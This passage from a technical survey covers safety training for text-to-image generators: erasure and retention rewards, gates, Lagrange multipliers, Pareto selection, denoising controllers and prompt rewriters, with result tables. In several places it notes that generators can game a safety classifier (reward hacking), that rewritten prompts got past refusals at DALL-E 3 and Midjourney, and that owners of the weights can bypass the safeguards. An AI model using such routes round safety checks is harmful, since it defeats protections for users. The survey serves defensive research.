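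The thresholds are also fairly lenient. If the CLIP similarity is about 0.3, the erasure reward is 1.3 − 3p, where p is the average Sensitive score, so it reaches 0.7 when p is 0.2. The rule can therefore start moving batches to retention while a fifth of the images generated from nudity prompts are still explicit.

When the target is an object or an artistic style, the erasure reward is the CLIP similarity alone, but the thresholds are the same. CLIP similarities are typically about 0.2 to 0.35, so m would stay below 0.4 and ρ would fall to its minimum. If the scores were multiplied by 100, m would stay above 0.7 and ρ would rise to its maximum. In both cases the balance would then stop changing, unless the code rescales the scores in some other way.

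### Results on FLUX and Stable Diffusion

*FlowErase-RL* compares the trained model with three other methods. ESD and EraseAnything fine-tune the generator without a safety reward, and DVE corrects the velocities during generation without training. NudeNet, which was not part of the reward, counted exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts.

The paper calls the third column of the table the attack success rate. On I2P, this is the number of detections as a percentage of the original model's, not the share of prompts that produce nudity. The fourth column counts only female breasts, genitals and buttocks. FID and CLIP score come from 30,000 COCO captions.

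| Method | All detections | Attack success (%) | Breasts, genitals, buttocks | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 602 | – | 207 | 21.98 | 31.33 |
| ESD | 419 | 69.60 | 133 | 21.60 | 31.06 |
| EraseAnything | 360 | 59.80 | 100 | 23.23 | 30.77 |
| DVE | 201 | 33.39 | 45 | 23.89 | 30.16 |
| Alternating rewards | 53 | 8.80 | 28 | 21.27 | 32.57 |

Training with the two rewards removed the most nudity by either count, but its lead over DVE is much smaller in the fourth column. Detections of female breasts fell from 188 to 13, while those of male genitals rose from 4 to 11. The counts for male genitals are small and may include NudeNet's mistakes, but a trainer should check whether the detector in the reward recognizes male nudity.

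FID and CLIP score were both slightly better than the original model's, which is unusual after safety training. One likely reason is that the retention reward is based directly on CLIP similarity, and some of the captions it uses come from the same collection as the test captions. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence of better pictures than it seems, but it suggests that the model still follows everyday captions.

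The same method did much more damage to Stable Diffusion 1.4, despite adjusting the balance automatically. Detections fell from 743 to 29, but FID rose from 34.86 to 56.38 and CLIP score fell from 33.11 to 28.35. *FlowErase-RL* suggests that the smaller model is more easily damaged.

### What the ablation tested

The paper ablates the two-reward design on only one object, a gas pump. "Erased" is the rate at which a classifier still recognized gas pumps, relative to the original model, and "kept" is the same rate for nine other objects.

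| Training | Erased object (%) | Kept objects (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 43.55 | 31.22 |
| Erasure reward only | 88.8 | 97.9 | 55.50 | 29.17 |
| Both rewards | 0.0 | 97.8 | 51.02 | 31.76 |

Erasure failed without the retention reward, which is surprising because every batch was then devoted to erasure. The paper doesn't explain why. The comparison also doesn't test the switching rule, because no run kept both rewards and held ρ constant. A constant share of retention batches, say 30%, might have worked just as well.

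Erasing several concepts from one model made the balance harder to maintain. The rate for the kept objects fell to 71.3% with five objects to erase, and FID rose to 75.07 with ten. *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 12 concepts at once, covering nudity, artistic style and objects. Nudity detections fell to 27.91% of the original count, and FID was 64.74.

Sun and colleagues got better results by first training a separate model for each concept. They then trained a single model, on its own partly denoised images, to imitate all 12 of these models, and the original generator on harmless prompts. Nudity detections were 10.96% of the original count, and the FID was 21.11.

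They also gradually raised the share of batches used to imitate the original generator, because imitation tended to dominate if it had its full share from the start. After that, they set the share with a threshold rule like the one above, but based it on the least-erased concept instead of an average. Someone training with separate safety rewards for nudity, violence and self-harm could likewise base the rule on the worst-scoring category, so that good results on two would not hide poor results on the third.

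### Giving unsafe images no credit

A gate gives an image its quality reward if its unsafe score is below some limit, and zero otherwise. An explicit image therefore can't outrank a safe one, however attractive it is. In the earlier group of four, the two explicit images had aesthetic scores of 6.0 and 6.4, and the other two had 5.5 and 5.3. With a gate, the rewards are 0, 0, 5.5 and 5.3, and the advantages are about −1.00, −1.00, 1.04 and 0.96.

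A gate also changes the balance without a schedule. When some images in a group pass and others fail, safety accounts for nearly all of the difference in reward. When every image passes, quality alone determines the update, and noise in classifier scores below the limit has no effect. The quality reward must always be positive, or a poor safe image could score lower than an explicit one.

The main weakness is at the start of training because, as with a yes-or-no judge, a group has no effect if every image fails. A trainer can avoid this by giving each passing image a reward of 1 plus its quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and each failing image a reward of 1 minus its unsafe score. If the limit on the unsafe score is 0.5, safe images get at least 1, unsafe images get at most 0.5, and the least unsafe image in a group where every image fails still gets the highest advantage.

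Most published gates for image generation concern quality. In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. An image got no reward unless its CLIP similarity to the original prompt exceeded 0.2. One version gave every image that passed the same reward. Another set the reward to the similarity multiplied by a factor that grew with aesthetic improvement.

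When Shekhawat and colleagues trained with the first version using ordinary GRPO, the average similarity on COCO prompts was 0.26. When they also lowered the reward of images that resembled others in the same group, to encourage variety, the average fell to 0.22 or 0.23. The gate gave no extra reward for similarity well above 0.2, so the pressure for variety pushed the average close to that limit. A safety gate with a limit of 0.5 could similarly leave many images with unsafe scores of 0.4, particularly if more revealing pictures earn higher aesthetic scores. The trainer should therefore set the limit well below the score at which images become unacceptable.

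A gate can also depend on the prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a reward that penalizes violations of the user's constraints only when a classifier labels the prompt as strict. The classifier agreed with human labels on 89.5% of 400 prompts. The same design could confine a safety reward to risky prompts, but many I2P prompts look harmless, and any prompt wrongly classified as harmless would get no safety training.

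### A limit on the unsafe rate

With weights, gates and switching rules, the trainer finds out the unsafe rate only by measuring it. Constrained optimization starts from the rate instead. The trainer asks for the highest quality reward subject to a limit d on the share of unsafe images, u. The algorithm maximizes

quality − λ(u − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of unsafe images. After each round it changes by

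λ ← max(0, λ + η(u − d))

The price rises while the generator exceeds the limit and falls when it is below. The constant η sets the speed.

Suppose the limit is 2%, η is 5, and λ starts at 1. These numbers are invented:

| Round | Unsafe share u | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | +2.9 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.40 | +1.9 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0.20 | +0.9 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 0.08 | +0.3 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0 | 7.0 |
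| 6 | 0.00 | −0.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 0.00 | −0.1 | 6.8 |

The multiplier λ rises quickly but falls slowly, because u can be far above a limit of 2% but never more than 2 points below it. If λ = 2 would keep the generator within the limit, λ would take at least 50 rounds to fall from 7 to 2, and the quality rewards would have too little influence during that time. A smaller η reduces the overshoot but delays the first improvement. A trainer can also cap λ or start it near a value that worked in a short run with fixed weights.

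Measuring u requires many images. With 64 images and a true rate of 2%, the standard error is 1.75 percentage points, nearly as large as the limit, so changes in λ would mostly reflect sampling noise. With 1,000 images, the standard error is 0.44 points. *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* (2024), which used multipliers to make diffusion models represent neglected classes of images, found the method sensitive to batch sizes, learning rates and the number of multiplier updates.

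### Evidence from driving

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) adapts GRPO to this kind of constraint. It standardizes quality and each type of violation separately, as GDPO does. Otherwise, raising one multiplier would also change the standard deviation that divides all the other terms, and the multipliers would no longer control the balance reliably. It also makes the weights sum to 1, so a large multiplier reduces the influence of quality instead of enlarging the whole update.

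The main test compares a gate, fixed weights and learned multipliers on the same task, planning a car's route. Each scene is scored from 0 to 1, and the score is zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. The gated version uses this score directly as its reward.

| Training | Ordinary scenes | Difficult synthetic scenes |
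|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Gate | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Fixed weights, best version | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Learned multipliers | 0.774 | 0.516 |

The gated model did worse than the untrained one even on the score it was trained to maximize. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to gating, which removes useful differences whenever a plan breaks any rule. Fixed weights did little better, although the test covered only two sets of weights. Learned multipliers did best of the four.

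The limit allowed violations in 1% of cases, but the model still left the drivable area in 7.2% of ordinary scenes and 17% of difficult ones. A constraint in training is therefore a target that the algorithm works toward but may not reach.

In a second experiment, on school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and made correctness a constraint. Their largest model was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 76.8% for one trained with GDPO, which had lost accuracy by shortening its answers. An image generator that increases its aesthetic reward by drawing nudes is exploiting the easier reward in much the same way.

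Multipliers have also been useful in training language models to avoid harmful answers, but the closest experiment with an image generator concerns copying. In *Steering Away from Memorization*, Karnik, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to keep a frozen Stable Diffusion model from reproducing its training images. The reward was CLIP similarity to the prompt, with a limit on the predicted risk of copying. Karnik and colleagues note that their measure of risk is a substitute for actual copying, so copying can still occur within the limit. Similarly, a limit on a classifier's unsafe scores does not guarantee that the images are safe.

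### What a constraint can promise

According to *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), alternating between the two updates converges in theory to the best solution if the problem meets a regularity condition. Roughly, this condition requires that some policy satisfy every limit with a margin.

Safety training can easily violate this condition. If the classifier wrongly flags 3% of harmless images, a generator that draws only harmless images will still exceed a limit of 2%. The multiplier would keep rising, and the generator would lose more and more quality as training pushed it to avoid false positives. The trainer should first measure the classifier's false positive rate on a few thousand images that people have checked, then set the limit above that rate.

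The limit also applies to an average, and *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) distinguishes such limits from rules that every image must satisfy. If 10% of the training prompts are explicit, a generator could produce unsafe images for 20% of them and still have an overall unsafe rate of 2%. Separate limits for explicit, borderline and harmless prompts would prevent this, but each limit needs its own multiplier and enough images to measure the unsafe rate for that type of prompt.

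### Pareto selection

Pareto methods compare images on all rewards at once, so they don't require choosing weights. One image dominates another if it scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of images that no other image dominates.

*Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with rewards for aesthetics, human preference, text alignment and positive sentiment. It finds the frontier in each batch and gives all other images zero reward, so only frontier images contribute to the update. *Calibrated Multi Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same kind of sorting to choose preferred and rejected images for preference training, and *POCA* applies it to images with lettering.

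None of these methods includes a safety reward, and adding one would not work well. In the earlier group of four, both explicit images have higher aesthetic and CLIP scores than both clothed ones but lower safety scores. Within each pair, one image is more attractive and the other matches the prompt better, so no image dominates any other and all four are on the frontier. The most attractive image is explicit, and it would stay on the frontier however explicit it was. The problem grows with the number of rewards. In a batch of 16 images with unrelated scores, the frontier contains 3.4 images on average for two rewards, 6.5 for three and 9.5 for four. To use Pareto selection safely, a trainer would have to exclude unsafe images with a gate before finding the frontier among the rest.

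In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the Pareto frontier as a target. They argue that the highest achievable reward differs between prompts, and that pushing every prompt toward one target leads to reward hacking. Before training, they generate 50 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo to find each prompt's frontier. Training then moves the scores of dominated images toward that frontier by optimal transport, which pairs these scores with frontier scores at the lowest total distance. Like DRaFT, the method requires rewards with usable gradients.

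The procedure also changes the set of rewards during training. GPT-4o regularly inspects the generated images for early signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, the procedure drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the model. GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples, and the checks added 0.4% to the cost. A trainer could use such a monitor with a safety reward, but would have to replace a failing safety classifier rather than just drop it.

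The method's images beat the original model's on all four quality rewards in 17.1% of cases, compared with 12.4% to 13.4% for four sets of fixed weights. On the two rewards that best predict human preference, they did so in 48.0% of cases, compared with 26.2% to 29.5% for the fixed weights. Human experts preferred the method's images to those from one of the fixed-weight sets in about 80% of comparisons. The four sets gave similar results, so a little more tuning of the weights would probably not have closed the gap.

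For safety training, the frontier would have to include safe images. If all 50 images for an explicit prompt are unsafe, the target is unsafe too. Ba and colleagues could rely on the original model for high-quality images, but a safety trainer may have to write clean versions of the prompts to get safe ones.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Tests on image generators | What the trainer sets | Main threat to stability | Control over the unsafe rate |
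|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Nudity | A weight for each reward | The right balance changes during training | None |
| Switching rewards | Nudity, objects, styles | Thresholds, step size, smoothing, limits on ρ | Slow reaction when safety gets worse | Indirect, through the average reward |
| Gate | Quality | A limit on each image's unsafe score | No signal when every image fails | None, but safe images outrank unsafe ones |
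| Multiplier | Copying, with a frozen generator | A limit on the unsafe rate, and η | Overshoot and noisy measurements | Aims at a chosen average rate |
| Pareto selection | Quality | No weights | Large frontiers with many rewards | None |

Switching between rewards has the most direct evidence, but it has more settings than a weighted sum, and its good results on FLUX may come more from the retention reward than from the switching. For a generator that already answers many risky prompts safely, a gate with graded scores for the failures is simpler and has only one important setting. A multiplier is the natural choice for a trainer who has to meet a stated limit, if the limit is achievable and each round includes enough images to measure the rate.

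Even a multiplier controls only the rate at which the classifier flags images as unsafe. If the classifier detects 80% of unsafe images and has no false positives, a flagged rate of 2% means a true rate of 2.5%. Training may widen that gap if the generator learns to produce unsafe images that the classifier misses.

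## Training a controller or a prompt rewriter and leaving the generator unchanged

A safety reward can also train a much smaller model while the generator stays frozen. This smaller model can adjust the denoising as it runs or rewrite the prompt beforehand. In either case, the smaller model is the policy, and the generator turns its actions into images.

Customers of a commercial image service can't retrain its generator, but they can change the prompts they send. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026) gives other reasons to leave the weights unchanged: changing them is expensive, has to be repeated whenever the content policy changes, and can damage unrelated abilities. The paper also criticizes safeguards that examine only the prompt, because its wording can be a poor guide to the image being generated.

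### A controller inside the denoising loop

Han and Lee trained a controller that monitors the picture as it forms. At every step, the generator's noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished latent:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε) / √ᾱ_t

Here z_t is the current noisy latent, ε is the predicted noise, and ᾱ_t is a known constant that is smaller at noisier steps. Early estimates are rough, and the estimate's CLIP similarity to the finished picture exceeds 0.90 only once about 15 of the 50 steps remain.

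Han and Lee score an estimate by decoding it into a picture and adding 0.4 times NudeNet's score to 0.6 times the score from OpenAI's moderation service. They list the service's endpoint as text-moderation-latest, an older OpenAI model that accepts only text, so it is unclear how it scored pictures. Decoding and calling an outside service at every check would be slow, so they trained a small network, the probe, to predict the combined score directly from the estimated latent. They trained it on 5,000 runs of the unmodified generator. The probe remained nearly as accurate when the controller was active, missing 6% of unsafe cases instead of 4%.

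On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the controller acts nine times per image, at every fifth step. It takes as input the probe's score, the step number, and simple statistics of the latent and the noise prediction, such as the mean and spread of each channel. It is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one decision to the next. It outputs a strength, a, between 0 and 1.

The strength determines how much of the unsafe direction to remove from the noise prediction. For each number in the prediction, let Δc be the change caused by the user's prompt, compared with no prompt, and let Δu be the change caused by a prompt for unsafe content. If both have the same sign and Δu is at least 0.05 in size, the user's prompt is pushing toward unsafe content there. The controller then reduces the push by

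3a · min(|Δc|, |Δu|)

Suppose Δc is 0.20, Δu is 0.12 and a is 0.5. Classifier-free guidance multiplies Δc by 7.5, so the prompt contributes 1.50, and the controller reduces this by 0.18. The reduction is never more than 3|Δc|, which is 0.60 here, so even at full strength the controller removes at most 40% of the prompt's contribution at that step. This limit protects the rest of the picture but may leave some unsafe content in place.

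### Step rewards and a final reward

Each decision earns a step reward. With the published settings, it is

r_t = λ_t (s_before − s_after) − 0.001a² − 0.05‖z − z_base‖²

The first term rewards a decrease in the probe's unsafe score, s. The second penalizes intervening, and the third penalizes drift from z_base, the latent the generator would have produced without the intervention.

Suppose λ_t is 0.5 and the unsafe score falls from 0.70 to 0.50, which adds 0.10 to the reward. A strength of 0.6 subtracts less than 0.0004. If the intervention changes each of the latent's 16,384 numbers by 0.01, the drift penalty subtracts 0.08. The drift penalty therefore provides nearly all the restraint on the controller.

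The weight λ_t rises from 0.1 at the start to 1.0 at the end because later estimates are more reliable. Lowering the unsafe score by 0.20 therefore gives a reward of 0.02 at the start and 0.20 at the end. This somewhat favors waiting, although composition is easiest to change early.

The finished image earns a final reward:

aesthetic score − unsafe score + 0.5 · CLIP score

The unsafe score here comes from the two original detectors, not the probe.

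Han and Lee trained the controller with PPO on 20,000 generated images, using a critic to predict future reward. PPO's usual clip range of 0.2 worked, whereas DDPO needed 0.0001, probably because each of the controller's actions is a single number instead of a whole latent.

### How well the controller works

Han and Lee tested the controller on 647 I2P prompts kept out of training. In their main results, the unsafe rate of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.41 to 0.21, but their ablation table lists 0.19 for the same controller. Their rates for the seven categories of harm average 0.19, which supports the lower figure.

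The difference matters because SAFREE, which steers generation without training, had a rate of 0.21, so the controller was either level with SAFREE or slightly ahead. A paired test on the unsafe scores favored the controller, as did a check with Q16, which was not part of the reward. The controller also did somewhat better on prompts altered to evade safeguards, with a rate of 0.17 against SAFREE's 0.20 and the unprotected model's 0.49. Its clearest advantage was in image quality, as FID rose from 14.43 to 15.76 with the controller and to 17.12 with SAFREE.

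About one image in five was still unsafe. Han and Lee also averaged the highest unsafe score from each batch of 25 images. This worst-case score fell from 0.95 to 0.68, still above their threshold of 0.5 for an unsafe image.

The next table shows what happened when they removed or replaced parts of the method.

| Version | Unsafe rate | Worst-case score | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 0.19 | 0.68 | 15.76 | 0.31 |
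| No step rewards | 0.31 | 0.82 | 15.92 | 0.29 |
| No final reward | 0.22 | 0.71 | 18.43 | 0.27 |
| Fixed strength of 0.5 | – | 0.76 | 17.21 | 0.28 |
| Whole unsafe direction removed | 0.23 | 0.72 | 17.84 | 0.27 |
| No memory | 0.22 | 0.71 | 16.12 | 0.29 |

Step rewards made the largest difference to safety. Han and Lee argue that this is because a single final score doesn't indicate which of the controller's decisions mattered. However, removing the step rewards also reduces the total weight on safety. A run with a larger unsafe penalty in the final reward would have separated the two effects. The final reward mainly preserved image quality.

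The fixed strength did worse than the learned one on both safety and quality, which supports training a controller. But Han and Lee tried only one fixed value, and a sweep might have found a better one. With 647 prompts, the 0.03 benefit of memory is small enough to be due to chance.

The controller is sensitive to how often it acts. Acting at every step lowered the unsafe rate to 0.17 but took 4.35 seconds per image, versus 2.05 seconds when acting every fifth step. Acting every sixth step instead of every fifth removes only one of the nine decisions, but the unsafe rate jumped to 0.34. Han and Lee attribute the jump to unsafe content spreading between checks.

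Another test used an attack that starts with a safe prompt, then switches to an unsafe one during denoising and alters the latent. When the switch came halfway through, the unsafe rate was 0.33 with the controller, 0.68 with SAFREE and 0.72 with no protection. When the switch came with only 15 steps left, the rate with the controller rose to 0.48. An attacker with this much access could turn the controller off, so the test is better evidence of how quickly the controller reacts than of practical security.

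Two of the limits Han and Lee acknowledge follow from the design. The probe can miss whatever its teachers miss, and one strength along one direction may not suit a prompt that combines several kinds of harm, such as nudity and violence.

Other methods intervene during generation without training a policy. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), an addition to safeguards such as SAFREE, also decides at each step how strongly to intervene. Sakurai and colleagues compare the estimated picture with prohibited concepts in CLIP's shared space. If it comes too close to one, they adjust the prompt's vectors and restart from the same noise. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (2024) minimizes Q16's score for each image. These methods avoid the computation needed for training, but the last two have to repeat their optimization for each image they correct.

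### Rewriting the prompt

A prompt rewriter is a language model that turns a risky prompt into a safer one before the generator receives it. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, trained one called POSI in three stages:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote prompts from I2P, which produced 3,390 pairs of unsafe and clean prompts.
2. LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, learned to imitate these rewrites.
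3. PPO trained LLaMA further on 842 other I2P prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew ten images for each rewrite, and the reward was their average score.

If q is Q16's probability that an image is inappropriate, the reward is

5(1 − q) + min(0.31, CLIP score) − 0.02 ln(π/π₀)

The last term is a KL penalty, which compares the rewrite's probability under the current model, π, with its probability under the model as it was after the second stage, π₀. Wu and colleagues capped the CLIP score because rewarding high text alignment made training unstable and the images less safe.

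Safety dominates this reward. A CLIP difference of 0.06 changes the reward as much as a difference of 0.012 in q. In the published version, the CLIP score compares the image with the rewritten prompt, not the original, so a rewrite that changes the subject completely can score as well on alignment as a faithful one. Only the KL penalty and the earlier imitation training keep the rewriter close to the user's request.

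Some of the rewrites that Wu and colleagues list stray far from the original prompts. A prompt for an armed robbery seen by a shop's cat became "individual engaging in a friendly interaction with the bodega cat", and one for a painting of a creepy person became "Soaring into enlightenment, charcoal drawing, sketch".

On 300 I2P prompts, POSI reduced the unsafe rate of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.49 to 0.24, as measured by Q16 and NudeNet. Imitation training alone reduced it to 0.38, so more than half of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The rate measured by a second classifier, which was not part of the reward, also fell, from 0.25 to 0.13.

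The rewriter also worked on generators it had not trained with, lowering the rate from 0.45 to 0.25 on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and from 0.43 to 0.23 on version 2.1. Wu and colleagues then rewrote 20 prompts that both DALL-E 3 and Midjourney had refused. DALL-E 3 accepted 18 of the rewritten prompts and Midjourney accepted 19, though acceptance by a service's filter doesn't prove that the resulting picture is safe.

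### Checking the picture before rewriting again

POSI never receives the resulting picture, so it may change a prompt that was already safe or stop at a rewrite that still produces an unsafe one. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, to rewrite prompts. The model receives the original prompt and the latest picture, then either writes a new prompt or answers "keep", which accepts the picture. The process stops after at most three rewrites.

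The model first learned from decisions that GPT-4.1 had made about I2P prompts and their pictures. Jeon and colleagues then trained it with GRPO, scoring each picture as

R = (1 − q) + β · CLIP score

The CLIP score compares the picture with the user's original prompt, so changing the subject lowers the reward. Here β is the weight on text alignment, not on a KL penalty.

The reward for a new prompt is the improvement in R over the current picture, and the reward for answering "keep" is a fixed 0.3. If text alignment is ignored, a picture with q = 0.20 can improve by at most 0.20, so keeping it gives a higher reward. If q is 0.80 and a rewrite lowers it to 0.10, the reward is 0.70, more than the reward for keeping the picture. The improvements from successive rewrites add up to the total improvement from the first picture to the last, so Jeon and colleagues could train the model on single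 rewrites instead of generating whole sequences.

The share of pictures still unsafe after three rounds depended on the size of the bonus: 16% for a bonus of 0.1, 13% for 0.3 and 29% for 0.5. With a bonus of 0.5, the model presumably accepted too many unsafe pictures.

The next table compares the two rewriters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. BLIP similarity, computed with an image-captioning model, measures how well the pictures match the original prompts.

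| Method | Unsafe rate, Q16 and NudeNet | Unsafe rate, second classifier | Second classifier, sexual prompts | BLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.48 | – |
| POSI | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.230 |
| Iterative refinement, one round | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.233 |
| Iterative refinement, three rounds | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.212 |

Iterative refinement looks much better than POSI when the evaluation includes Q16, the classifier used in both methods' rewards. On the second classifier alone, the two methods were almost equal after one round of refinement, and POSI did better on sexual prompts. After three rounds, iterative refinement was slightly ahead overall and equal on sexual prompts, but its images matched the original prompts less well.

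The 3-billion-parameter model also seldom left a picture alone. It answered "keep" for only 8% of pictures in the first round, although about half of the originals were not unsafe by the first measure. A 7-billion-parameter version kept 37% in the first round. After three rounds, its unsafe rate was 0.16 and its BLIP similarity was 0.239, so it was slightly less safe than the smaller model but had better text alignment.

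### What rewriting costs on harmless prompts

Both rewriters were trained only on I2P prompts, which include few ordinary requests that should be left unchanged. In *SPOT*, Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) tested both with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on harmless COCO captions. The CLIP score fell from 33.42 to 28.49 with POSI and to 30.10 with iterative refinement. AlignGuard, which adds trained safety modules to the generator, lowered it only to 32.27.

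In SPOT, a language model with no special training proposes rewrites, and a vision-language model checks the resulting picture. SPOT scored 33.36 on the same captions and had the lowest unsafe rate on I2P, at 0.06, compared with 0.08 for iterative refinement and 0.15 for POSI. Lee and colleagues designed SPOT, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Still, the result suggests that a rewriter doesn't need reinforcement learning if a capable model checks the resulting pictures.

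They also prove a lower limit on how much any safeguard must change a generator's output. If 60% of the images for a prompt are unsafe and the target is 5%, at least 55% of the probability has to move to safe ones. If a prompt already meets the target, nothing has to change. The loss on COCO captions is therefore avoidable. Training a rewriter on harmless prompts too, with a reward for leaving them unchanged, might reduce it.

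### Comparing the three placements

The table compares one example of each approach. The generator column describes SafeDiffusion-R1, by Kumar and colleagues, and the rewriter column describes iterative refinement.

| | Generator | Controller | Prompt rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained part | LoRA add-on, 2.4 million parameters | 0.8 million parameters, plus 0.4 million in the probe | LoRA add-on to a 3-billion-parameter model |
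| Training | 72 GPU-hours on AMD MI210s | 20,000 images on one Nvidia A6000 | About 2.5 hours on one Nvidia A100 |
| Extra work per image | None after merging the add-on | Nine checks and corrections | Up to three model calls and three more images |
| Use with another generator | Needs retraining | Needs retraining | Works without retraining |
| Access to the generator | Weights | Each denoising step | Prompt and finished image |

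Han and Lee don't give a training time, but generating 20,000 images at about two seconds each would take 11 hours. Training the controller therefore takes little compute, but each generator needs its own controller because the latents and noise predictions differ between models. A rewriter is the easiest of the three to reuse and the only one that works with a closed service. Iterative refinement can take the most compute to run, since one request may require four images.

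The main weakness of a controller or rewriter is that anyone who has the generator's weights can leave it out. Setting the controller's strength to 0 gives exactly the original noise prediction, and a user can bypass a rewriter by sending the prompt straight to the generator. Either step restores all of the original model's unsafe behavior without any retraining.

Merging a trained add-on into the generator's weights offers more protection than a separate controller or rewriter, but only if users can't get the original model. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 are already public, so a user who wants unsafe images can use those instead. Controllers and rewriters are therefore best suited to hosted services, where users can't reach the generator directly.

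A hosted service can also put a prompt rewriter in front of a generator fine-tuned for safety. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding POSI to a generator fine-tuned with ESD. The unsafe rate on I2P stayed at 0.24, but on 30 prompts built from templates that strongly provoke unsafe images, it fell from 0.70 to 0.32. If the generator's weights leaked, only the protection from fine-tuning would remain.

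## Checking whether the trained model is safer

The average safety reward rises when the generator produces fewer unsafe images, but also when it produces unsafe images that the judge misses. Suppose a detector misses 5% of photographic nudes and 60% of painted ones. When 9% of the generator's nudes are paintings, the detector misses about 10% of all its nudes. If training shifts the mix until 82% are paintings, the same detector misses about 50%.

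The training curve can't show such a shift, because it is based on the same detector's scores. The choice of judge can matter a lot, as it did for the prompt rewriters in the previous section. Iterative refinement looked far safer than POSI when the test included Q16, which was part of both methods' rewards, but only slightly safer on a classifier that neither reward used.

### Which detector trained the model and which one tested it

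The table lists the safety judges in the main experiments. A held-out detector is one that played no part in the reward.

| Experiment | Safety judge in the reward | Judge in the test | Held-out detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, ShieldDiff | NudeNet | NudeNet | None |
| Vysotskyi and colleagues, Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning | Falconsai's classifier | NudeNet | NudeNet |
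| Han and Lee, controller | NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service | The same two, then Q16 | Q16 |
| Kumar and colleagues, SafeDiffusion-R1 | HPSv2, which is based on CLIP | NudeNet and Q16 | Both, but Q16 also uses CLIP |
| *FlowErase-RL* | NSFW-Detection-DL | NudeNet | NudeNet |

ShieldDiff has the weakest test because it uses no held-out detector. The other nudity results are more credible, but two classifiers can fail on the same kinds of images, such as artistic nudity.

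A detector also stops being fully held out when the trainer uses it to choose settings or pick which saved model to keep. Kumar and colleagues chose the strength of their safety shift by comparing nudity rates on validation prompts. If NudeNet measured those rates, it slightly influenced the final model.

### The controller under a held-out detector

Han and Lee tested their controller with Q16 on three versions of Stable Diffusion. The table shows the share of images Q16 flagged for 647 I2P prompts, before and after adversarial changes to the prompts.

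| Method | 1.5, original | 1.5, adversarial | 2.0, original | 2.0, adversarial | 3.0, original | 3.0, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| SLD (Max) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SAFREE | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| UCE | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Controller | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

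On the original prompts with version 1.5, the rate fell by 53% when measured with Q16 and by 49% when measured with the two detectors in the reward. If the controller had mainly learned to exploit those two detectors, the improvement measured with Q16 would have been much smaller.

The controller's lead over SAFREE is less certain. It ranges from 0 to 0.05, and the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 0.02 if the samples are independent. But the controller never did worse than SAFREE, and the true uncertainty is probably smaller because both methods were tested on the same prompts.

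This check is also weaker for nudity than for other harms. Q16 was trained on a dataset with little or no nudity, and Han and Lee report its results only for all seven categories combined. If the controller had learned to produce nudes that NudeNet misses, Q16 might miss many of them too.

### Correcting a flagged rate for the judge's mistakes

The share of images that a detector flags is not the share that is unsafe. Let u be the true unsafe share, m the miss rate (the share of unsafe images the detector fails to flag) and a the false alarm rate (the share of safe images it flags). The flagged share f is then

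f = u(1 − m) + (1 − u)a

Solving for u gives

u = (f − a) / (1 − m − a)

Suppose the detector flags 3% of the trained generator's images. With a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2%, the true unsafe share is 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. If training has raised the miss rate to 50%, the true unsafe share is 0.01/0.48, or about 2.1%. The next table shows both cases for 1,000 images, rounded to whole images.

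| Images | Miss rate 10% | Miss rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Safe but flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Unsafe but missed | 1 | 10 |

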